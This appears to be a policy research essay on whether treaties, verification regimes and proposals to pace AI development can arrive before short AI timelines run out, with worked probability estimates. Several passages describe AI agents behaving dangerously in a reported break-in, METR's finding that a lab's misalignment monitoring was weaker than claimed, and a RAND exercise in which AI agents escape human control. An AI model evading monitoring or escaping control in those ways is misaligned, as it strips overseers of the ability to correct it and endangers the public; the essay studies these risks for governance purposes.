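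Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's safety from within instead of relying on what it publishes. This goes further than the accord's outside auditor. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed making such evaluators a legal requirement. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had backed his September call for a slowdown, but backing a call requires little of a company and doesn't let outsiders see its internal records.

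Two reports by METR show what outsiders can learn from better access. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

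This matters a lot for premise 4, which holds that a laboratory can do enough in the time left. A model that is safe only because it can't yet do much harm will stop being safe as it improves, unless something else keeps it safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives a reason to think this could happen soon. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

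Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, but a company would also give this reason if the evidence were embarrassing. Readers can't see the evidence that METR saw, so they have to trust METR's judgment. Embedded evaluators would have the same problem unless they could report in full to someone with the power to act, such as a regulator.

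Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the outside review that led to this criticism. Governments can learn quite precisely from such reviews what is wrong, but the reviews don't oblige a company to fix it.

### What reached which stage

The table sorts these responses by the furthest of the five stages each had reached by early December 2026. A company's own measure counts as having entered into force once the company has put it into practice.

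| Response | Date | Furthest stage reached | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | | | |
| Early access to models (executive order) | June | In use, but voluntary and unpublished | Weeks |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | In force, then lifted | Days |
| House "kill switch" bill | By 23 July | Draft legal text | Days to weeks |
| Sanders–Casar bill | September | Proposal | About two months |
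| Senate inquiries and hearing | 10–30 September | Attention | About two months |
| FTC investigation | Summer to October | Existing staff at work, no ruling | Months |
| US–China incident channel | 20–25 September | Decision | Under a week from proposal |
| US–China AI dialogue | May to September | Decision; no separate November session announced | Four months from first discussion |
| Understanding on military AI | 19 November | Decision; no details published | Four months after the break-in |
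| Chip restrictions | 16–19 November | In force | Three days |
| **Companies** | | | |
| Slower release of an OpenAI model | After the break-in | In force | Probably days to weeks |
| OpenAI's report on the break-in | Late August | Published with redactions | One to two months |
| White House accord | 29 September | Text signed, voluntary | Over two months |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | By November | Decision; METR has seen internal data | Months |

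The dates show when a response became public, and some of the work must have begun earlier.

Almost all the responses that took only days either used existing powers or created no obligations. The Commerce Department already had export controls, and OpenAI could postpone its own release. Most arrangements between several parties took months, even though they were voluntary. The exception was the US–China incident channel, which took less than a week from proposal to agreement. None of these responses had produced a new binding limit on AI training, and no new body had inspectors at work.

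The companies were not much quicker than the governments. Six of them took over two months to agree on a page of voluntary commitments, and they needed a president's involvement to do it. Individual companies and government departments could act faster. As with earlier AI laws and standards, agreement usually took longer when more parties were involved.

### Was this a fast response?

Governments and companies arguably responded quickly, especially given how little went wrong in the incidents. Within five months of the break-in, the two strongest AI powers had agreed to warn each other about accidents, the leading companies had accepted outside audits in principle, and federal investigators were demanding documents. In June the government had also shown that it could take a leading model off the market. Someone who thought that institutions were useless on a short timeline would probably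 not have predicted all of this.

The unfavourable reading is that most of the response was talk. Earlier events give this reading considerable support, because governments and companies had done similar things without an incident to prompt them. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The accord, the dialogue and the understanding on military AI each go only a little further than these earlier steps.

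The incident channel and the investigations are the clearest new measures after July. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was more forceful than either, but it came too early for the break-in to have caused it. The incidents therefore seem to have greatly increased attention but led to almost no new binding rules.

For people with short AI timelines, the most useful lesson of 2026 may be that a president can do a lot to limit AI without Congress. This helps only if the president wants to limit it. The Commerce Department used the same kind of power to hold back two American models in June and China in November, but the next administration could choose not to use it for either purpose.

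### Why a worse incident might go differently

The Hugging Face break-in had no victims voters could see on television. In the study of gun laws, only shootings that killed ten or more people seemed to move both parties. AI could cause a similar shock. At the September hearing, an executive from the cybersecurity firm Dragos told senators about a hacker who had used AI to try to break into a Mexican water utility. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The executive added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks. If a similar attack cut off the water in an American city, Congress might pass a law within weeks, but that law could as easily address utilities or foreign hackers as AI training.

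It is also too early to call the lack of new laws a failure. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, states had adopted two treaties, a stronger response than any that followed the Hugging Face incident. But they did not decide to negotiate the treaty on preventing accidents until five years after the explosion, so anyone judging the response in September 1986 would have missed it. The bills of 2026 may similarly provide the text for a law in 2028, though that could be too late.

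A single year also covers only one American administration, and Trump said openly that he did not want new guardrails. The year is therefore better evidence of what his administration wanted to do than of what a government can do. Under a president who favoured limits, the same incidents might have led to a licensing law, or to a long fight with Congress over one.

Finally, governments can respond only to incidents they hear about. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that many are never made public. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Hugging Face, a separate company, could have noticed and disclosed it anyway. If a more dangerous failure stays inside the laboratory where it happens, none of the five stages will begin.

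## What can be prepared before a crisis, and what slowing AI would add

An institution that looks likely to come too late could still come in time if people shorten its lead time or push back the point of no return. Suppose that preparation takes *p* off the lead time and slowing AI delays the point of no return by *d*. The institution is then ready in time if

*s* + *L* − *p* < *R* + *d*.

Preparation that saves an institution a month helps it as much as a one-month slowdown in AI would. But drafting a treaty on data centres in advance saves time only for that treaty, whereas a slowdown gives more time to every institution and to alignment researchers. A slowdown also has greater drawbacks, because it postpones the benefits of AI, and a country that slows alone uses up its lead over its rivals.

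### What Chatham House wants ready in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to leave no time for negotiating from scratch, so they recommend doing as much as possible beforehand. The table sorts their main proposals by the stage of the response each would shorten.

| Proposal | Stage it shortens | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint investigations into what caused an incident, and practice in explaining it to the public | Attention | Companies may keep the incident secret |
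| Back-channels between governments | Decision | Both sides have to want an agreement |
| Emergency powers that start under conditions set in advance | Decision, legal text and entry into force | Officials have to show that the conditions hold |
| Draft treaties with agreed "red lines" | Legal text | Disputes over enforcement and cost, then ratification |
| AI safety institutes with a formal role in crises | Working capacity | Hiring, money and legal powers |
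| Shutdown switches and monitoring | Working capacity | Companies have to build them |

The emergency powers would save the most time, because a legislature could pass them now and leave them dormant until specified conditions were met. Officials could then immediately demand data from a company or restrict its operations. OSHA's emergency power shows the risk of choosing conditions that are hard to prove. Investigators could confirm in days that "an AI system has copied itself onto computers outside the company", but they could argue for months about whether a system poses "an unacceptable risk of loss of control".

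A treaty drafted in advance would probably save less time than it seems to. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle its scope and main obligations early, and to draft it in separate parts so that negotiators can use the ones that suit the crisis. To make this easier, they would leave the hardest questions, about enforcement, sharing costs and limits on sovereignty, until states approve the treaty. But those questions often take the most time to settle, as with the missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

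None of the proposals does much to speed up ratification. Drafters could help by requiring only a few states to ratify for a treaty to take effect, as they did for the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Some preparation doesn't need a treaty. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

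They also want the safety institutes to run international response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. This is realistic, but it leaves out China. They look to the companies for shutdown switches because they think binding global rules on autonomous systems in a crisis are decades away at best. Their plan for public institutions therefore depends partly on what the companies do first.

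### How long verification would take to build

A treaty limiting AI training also needs a way for each side to check on the other without learning its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describe how this could work for data centres:

1. While a data centre runs, trusted hardware records a short code for each piece of software and data it uses. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would expose anyone who later tried to substitute different data.
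2. The company or state being checked sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Both governments see the result, but neither sees the other's models.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes. Alternatively, engineers could attach new devices to the network equipment that connects the chips.

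Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, or "within a few years", as they say elsewhere. Five years would take up an entire short timeline, so work that starts only after a crisis could easily finish too late. However, they assumed difficult conditions, including developers being able to train a large model across many small data centres. An agreement that covered only the largest sites might take less time to prepare for, but would be easier to evade.

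Individual parts of the system differ widely in how soon they could be ready.

| Method | Estimated time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Devices attached outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
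| One design for a tamper-proof processor that watches a chip | Under two years to design and test, then fitting | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. It finds that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips to confirm that they are still in the building. Counting doesn't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might keep its fast internal links but have an outside link that is fast enough to send out a model's answers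 and too slow for the group to join a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

The quickest methods require governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, the thing they are least willing to do. The methods that would make inspections less intrusive take longest to develop. Frightened governments might accept the intrusion, and Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on their doing so.

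*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is more cautious about the technology. It describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation, three technical and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and spies). The human methods could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research improves them. Baker and colleagues do not say how many years that research would take.

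All these estimates are judgments about technology that mostly doesn't exist yet, and they leave out the time governments would take to decide to fund it. But work on verification can go on during negotiations. If an agreement takes four years to negotiate, as Guest estimates, and serious work on verification starts a year before the talks, both could be ready at the same time.

Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes projects at two companies. Amodo is building a pilot that reruns computations from a rack of Nvidia chips to check what the chips were doing. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if governments want this technology. Their pilots are also small compared with the projects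 that concern Baker and colleagues, which use thousands of chips for months.

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have also written a full draft agreement. It limits the number of computing operations in a training run and requires the parties to track AI chips and check how they are used. In 2025, the drafters believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But they warned that new ways of developing AI could weaken it, so someone has to keep paying for people who can revise it.

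### What players lacked in simulated crises

RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises called *Infinite Potential*, in which players advise the American president during an invented AI crisis. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, reports 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario that RAND began running in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

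The players in all four sessions had trouble choosing a response before they knew the cause. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese aggression, perhaps around Taiwan. If an AI was acting by itself, they wanted China's help locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. In most of the historical crises, governments knew within days what had happened, so those cases may understate how long a decision would take after an AI attack.

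Players also lacked several practical things:

- a quick way to work out where an AI agent came from and whether someone had deployed it deliberately
- a means of switching off particular machines without switching off everything
- staff who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model, since most of the experts work for companies
- a plan written before the crisis
- a back-channel to China for discussing an AI that nobody controls

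The new US–China incident channel could meet the last of these needs once the two governments decide who will answer it. The other needs are mostly for working capacity. Even with a signed treaty, the players would not have known which machines to unplug.

Of the 50 players, only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same session. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The findings therefore partly reflect what analysts expect officials to lack. A two-hour game also can't show how long a real government would take, or whether the missing tools would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the second question by giving some of the tools to future players.

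Other scenarios exposed different gaps. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises they ran with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful in any pandemic. RAND Europe and its partners ran similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

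*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already succeeded and asks the government for support. Players struggled to judge whether such claims were true. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Better preparation would have helped either group act faster, including the one that wanted to race.

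### Can anyone design an institution too early?

Leicht argues that even well-designed agreements usually fail if they are drawn up before governments want them. After the First World War, the great naval powers kept building battleships for four years, despite the expense and many sensible arguments for stopping. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht thinks even a clever proposal could not have replaced that change in incentives.

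Leicht sees the same problem in AI, since the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty. Researchers have made progress on verification, but a method that works technically may not satisfy two governments that suspect each other of cheating. Leicht therefore expects international rules to come out of emergency summits, each dealing with one narrow danger.

The naval treaty also illustrates why preparation helps. When the conference opened in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, already had a detailed plan for which ships each navy should scrap. The powers signed the treaty less than three months later. The change in incentives made an agreement possible, and the plan probably sped it up.

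Leicht accepts much of this, and recommends keeping workable proposals "in the drawer". These should be short and divisible, so that tired leaders at a late-night summit can adopt one part and ignore the rest. Leicht therefore disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues mostly about what to draft, and would spend little time on a comprehensive AI organisation and much more on, say, two pages about AI-designed viruses. That advice seems right for the first weeks after a crisis. But two pages would not create an inspectorate, and if the next crisis is the last chance to limit AI training, a narrow agreement would use up that chance.

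Tools and skills stay useful longer than political compromises. A compromise fails when a government changes its mind about what AI is for, as Leicht says happened during the negotiation of the AI Act. A device that records which program a chip is running would still be useful after such a change. It can become outdated when chips change, but its engineers would know how to build the next one. There is therefore a good case for funding verification research even if all of Leicht's pessimism about treaties is justified.

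### The proposals to pace AI

The alternative is to make more time by slowing AI. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In such research, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. More than 1,300 people signed, according to the think tank IFP. Developing the means to slow down is itself a form of preparation. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for this purpose.

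Amodei went further in September. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous AI from models that weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved in ways that would have been catastrophic in a more capable system. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

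His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

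Anthropic committed itself to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would impose more on every leading company. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block dangerous models before release, during training or during internal use.

The most specific new idea is a waiting period. When a company finishes a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. The company could still do research with its older models, so a 90-day wait would not delay progress by a full 90 days for every new model. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

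Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short, estimating that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks companies need to stop, and compares the proposal to slowing slightly while driving through thick fog near a cliff.

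### Whether rivals would slow down too

If the United States slows and China doesn't, the slowdown can add only about as much time as the American lead. After that, a Chinese company would build the dangerous system instead. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than that lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause immediately, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

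Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would protect the American lead with export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The two policies may conflict, since China has less reason to help a country restricting its access to chips. But if China is falling further behind, it might gain more from an agreement that slows everyone.

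The problem exists within the United States too. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier in the year, Scientific American quoted one sceptic who said that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk did endorse Amodei's September proposal, but only a law that applied to every leading company would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

### Pacing needs institutions too

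A pacing law would also take time to set up, and it would help only if pacing started before the point of no return. Congress would have to pass the law, and an agency would have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and check that companies aren't secretly using them for research. If that took four years, it wouldn't help a licensing agency that also took four years to set up.

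Some kinds of pacing need much less. A company can begin a waiting period by itself, as Anthropic plans to, and embedded evaluators could check records of which model its researchers used. The government has already held back models under existing powers. These measures could cover the first few months while Congress works on a law. They are fragile, because a company can drop a voluntary wait as soon as a competitor overtakes it.

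Simple rules would help as well. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Inspectors would still need to separate research from other uses, but they would be measuring a quantity instead of arguing about how dangerous a model is. If timelines are short, a crude limit that officials can enforce next year may be more useful than a precise one that needs a new science of risk assessment.

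### Who would set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his company shouldn't design the rules for its own industry. Karpf's main objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but governments require those supervisors to be there and can impose large fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Pay is another weakness. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's engineers will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and may avoid offending a future employer. If the company's own investors pay them well, they aren't independent.

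Karpf was criticising the September essay. The November outline addresses part of that criticism by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power to block models. It doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or remove the suspicion that Anthropic favours rules that it already follows and that its competitors would find expensive.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf has a similar worry but wants tougher enforcement by the state, and points to the FTC's existing powers. Sacks, however, had praised an accord under which the companies police themselves. If the objection is that companies have too much influence over the rules, self-regulation makes that problem worse.

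Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan has so far found little support outside Anthropic. Even a sympathetic Congress would find it hard to set the pace of AI development without relying on the companies, because they employ most of the people who can tell how much more capable a new model is than the last one.

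## A worked estimate of whether an agreement could arrive in time

Whether preparation or pacing could allow a treaty to arrive in time depends on how much time there would be without them. Forecasts of powerful AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the forecasters are dating

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In an earlier interview, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Demis Hassabis expects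 AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. If that is closer to full AGI, Hassabis expects it years sooner than Legg does, even though the dates they give are similar.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a harder target in April and May 2026. Its version of AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed, which could be well after it was built. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25%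 chance by 2039.

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the discussion Patel hosted, he also gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will start improving itself through better software alone, so fast that ten years of progress might take six months. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. For a treaty, Erdil's 10–20% matters more than his 2040 date, because a limit on training would probably have to be in place before this rapid improvement began.

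In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, also forecast very short timelines. They expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive probably in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

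These forecasts can change much faster than governments can negotiate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that during the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The group now thinks this has happened.

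Its main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess was that overall progress had doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back, which might leave negotiators some time even after AI research is automated.

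### The time-horizon trend

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach a working month in about ten months and a working year in a little under two years.

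The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that would move the dates by only about four months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

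It is less clear that the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work grew at METR's rate, it would lag by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend. Four months is a short time to judge a growth rate, but if the difference persists, the lag will keep growing.

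AI is also weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fully automating AI research would require this kind of judgment, for example to choose which problem to work on next.

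### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

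Some of the misses were large. Todd was more bullish than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured one of 3.1 hours before their survey closed.

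Other forecasting records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, instead predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%.

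This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities over the next year or two, but a weaker reason to dismiss the panel's forecast of 2050, which depends on AI outperforming people in whole occupations, not just on tests. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

None of these forecasts gives a date for the point of no return, which could come before or after any of the milestones. The calculation below therefore uses several values for the time remaining.

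### The chance of signing in time

Every input to the calculation is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| When the clock starts | Today, as if the risk awareness moment had just happened |
| Time from then to a signed agreement | Median 4 years, with a 90% range of 2 to 8 (Guest's forecast, based on past treaties) |
| Shape of the uncertainty about that time | Lognormal |
| Time remaining until the point of no return | 2, 3, 5 or 10 years, then an uncertain number |
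| Chance that the two governments negotiate seriously | 40% (Guest's judgment) |

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits negotiations because their length cannot be negative but is occasionally very long. It also fits Guest's range of two to eight years, which runs from half the four-year median to double it.

If *m* is the median time to signature and *t* is the time remaining, the chance of signing in time is

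*P* = Φ( ln(*t* / *m*) / σ ).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The spread, σ, comes from the 90% range. On a bell curve, the upper end of that range is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(8 / 4) / 1.645 ≈ 0.42.

With three years remaining, the full working is

*P* = Φ( ln(3 / 4) / 0.42 ) = Φ( −0.288 / 0.42 ) ≈ Φ( −0.68 ) ≈ 25%.

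This 25% applies only if the governments negotiate seriously. Multiplying it by the 40% chance that they do gives 10%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including a median of two years, which would apply if preparation halves the time needed.

| Time remaining | Signed in time, median 4 years | After multiplying by 40% | Signed in time, median 2 years | After multiplying by 40% |
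|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% | 83% | 33% |
| 5 years | 70% | 28% | 99% | 39% |
| 10 years | 99% | 39% | Over 99% | 40% |

With ten years left, preparation hardly changes the chance of an agreement in time, because almost any serious negotiation would finish by then. The chance depends instead on whether the governments want an agreement at all. Speed matters a great deal if only two or three years are left.

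Halving the median is optimistic, because draft treaties usually leave the hardest questions open. If preparation saved one year instead of two, the chance of signing within three years would be 50%, or 20% after allowing for the possibility that the governments are unwilling. Leaving nuclear safeguards agreements out of Guest's reference classes lowers the median to about three years, which gives the same figures without any preparation.

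Pacing instead lengthens the time remaining. If it turned two years into three, the chance of signing in time would rise from 5% to 25%. The two months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would raise the chance only from 5% to about 7%.

### When the time remaining is uncertain

Nobody knows that exactly three years remain. Suppose instead that the time remaining is also lognormal, with a median of three years and a spread of 0.8. Its 90% range is then from about ten months to eleven years. If it is independent of how long the negotiations take, the two spreads combine, and

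*P* = Φ( ln(3 / 4) / √(0.42² + 0.8²) ) ≈ Φ( −0.32 ) ≈ 38%.

After multiplying by 40%, the chance of an agreement in time is about 15%.

Uncertainty about the deadline raises the chance of an agreement in time from 25% to 38%, because extra time raises the chance more than lost time lowers it. With a fixed three years, an agreement is already unlikely, so a shorter deadline can't reduce the chance by much. Almost four-fifths of the 38% comes from cases where more than four years remain, so someone working on a treaty with these beliefs is relying mostly on timelines being longer than their own median estimate.

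The choice of forecaster affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. With the same spread of 0.8, a median of one year, which is roughly Kokotajlo's view, gives a 6% chance of signing in time. A median of 14 years, which matches Erdil's forecast of 2040, gives 92%. Multiplying by 40% reduces these to about 3% and 37%.

### Choosing between a treaty and laboratory work

Someone choosing where to work also needs to know how much good each option would do. Governance work is worth more than laboratory work if

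*chance the agreement arrives in time × risk it removes > risk the laboratory work removes*.

Both sides of the comparison should involve the same amount of effort. In this example, which uses invented risk figures to show how the rule works, an agreement would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and the same effort in laboratories would reduce it by two.

If five years remain, the chance of an agreement in time is 28%, so governance work is worth 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 points. That is more than the two points for laboratory work, so governance work is the better choice. If three years remain, the chance is 10%, and governance work is worth only one point, half as much as laboratory work.

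The two options are equally good when the chance of an agreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, which happens with four years remaining. That threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers. If laboratory work would remove only half a point, governance work would be the better choice even with three years left. If laboratory work would remove five points, governance work would never be better, because the chance of an agreement cannot exceed 40%.

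The rule also gives a value for preparation. With three years left, halving the negotiating time raises the chance of an agreement arriving in time from 10% to 33%. That increase of about 23 percentage points would reduce risk by 2.3 points, slightly more than the laboratory work would. Preparing for a treaty could therefore be the best option even when negotiating one from scratch would not be.

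However, the rule credits governance workers with the whole chance of an agreement, though governments might reach one without them. Suppose that, with five years left, the chance would be 20% without the extra work and 28% with it. The work then adds eight percentage points to the chance of an agreement and reduces risk by only 0.8 points, less than laboratory work does. The same correction applies to laboratory work, since a company might have hired someone else to do it.

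### What the estimate leaves out

This estimate counts the time until governments sign, but an agreement removes little risk until someone can enforce it. If inspectors need a year after the signature to start work, five remaining years leave only four for negotiations, and the chance of finishing in time falls from 70% to 50%. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to enter into force after it was opened for signature. A gap that long would leave one year for negotiations and almost no chance of finishing them. Building the means of verification during the talks would shorten the gap.

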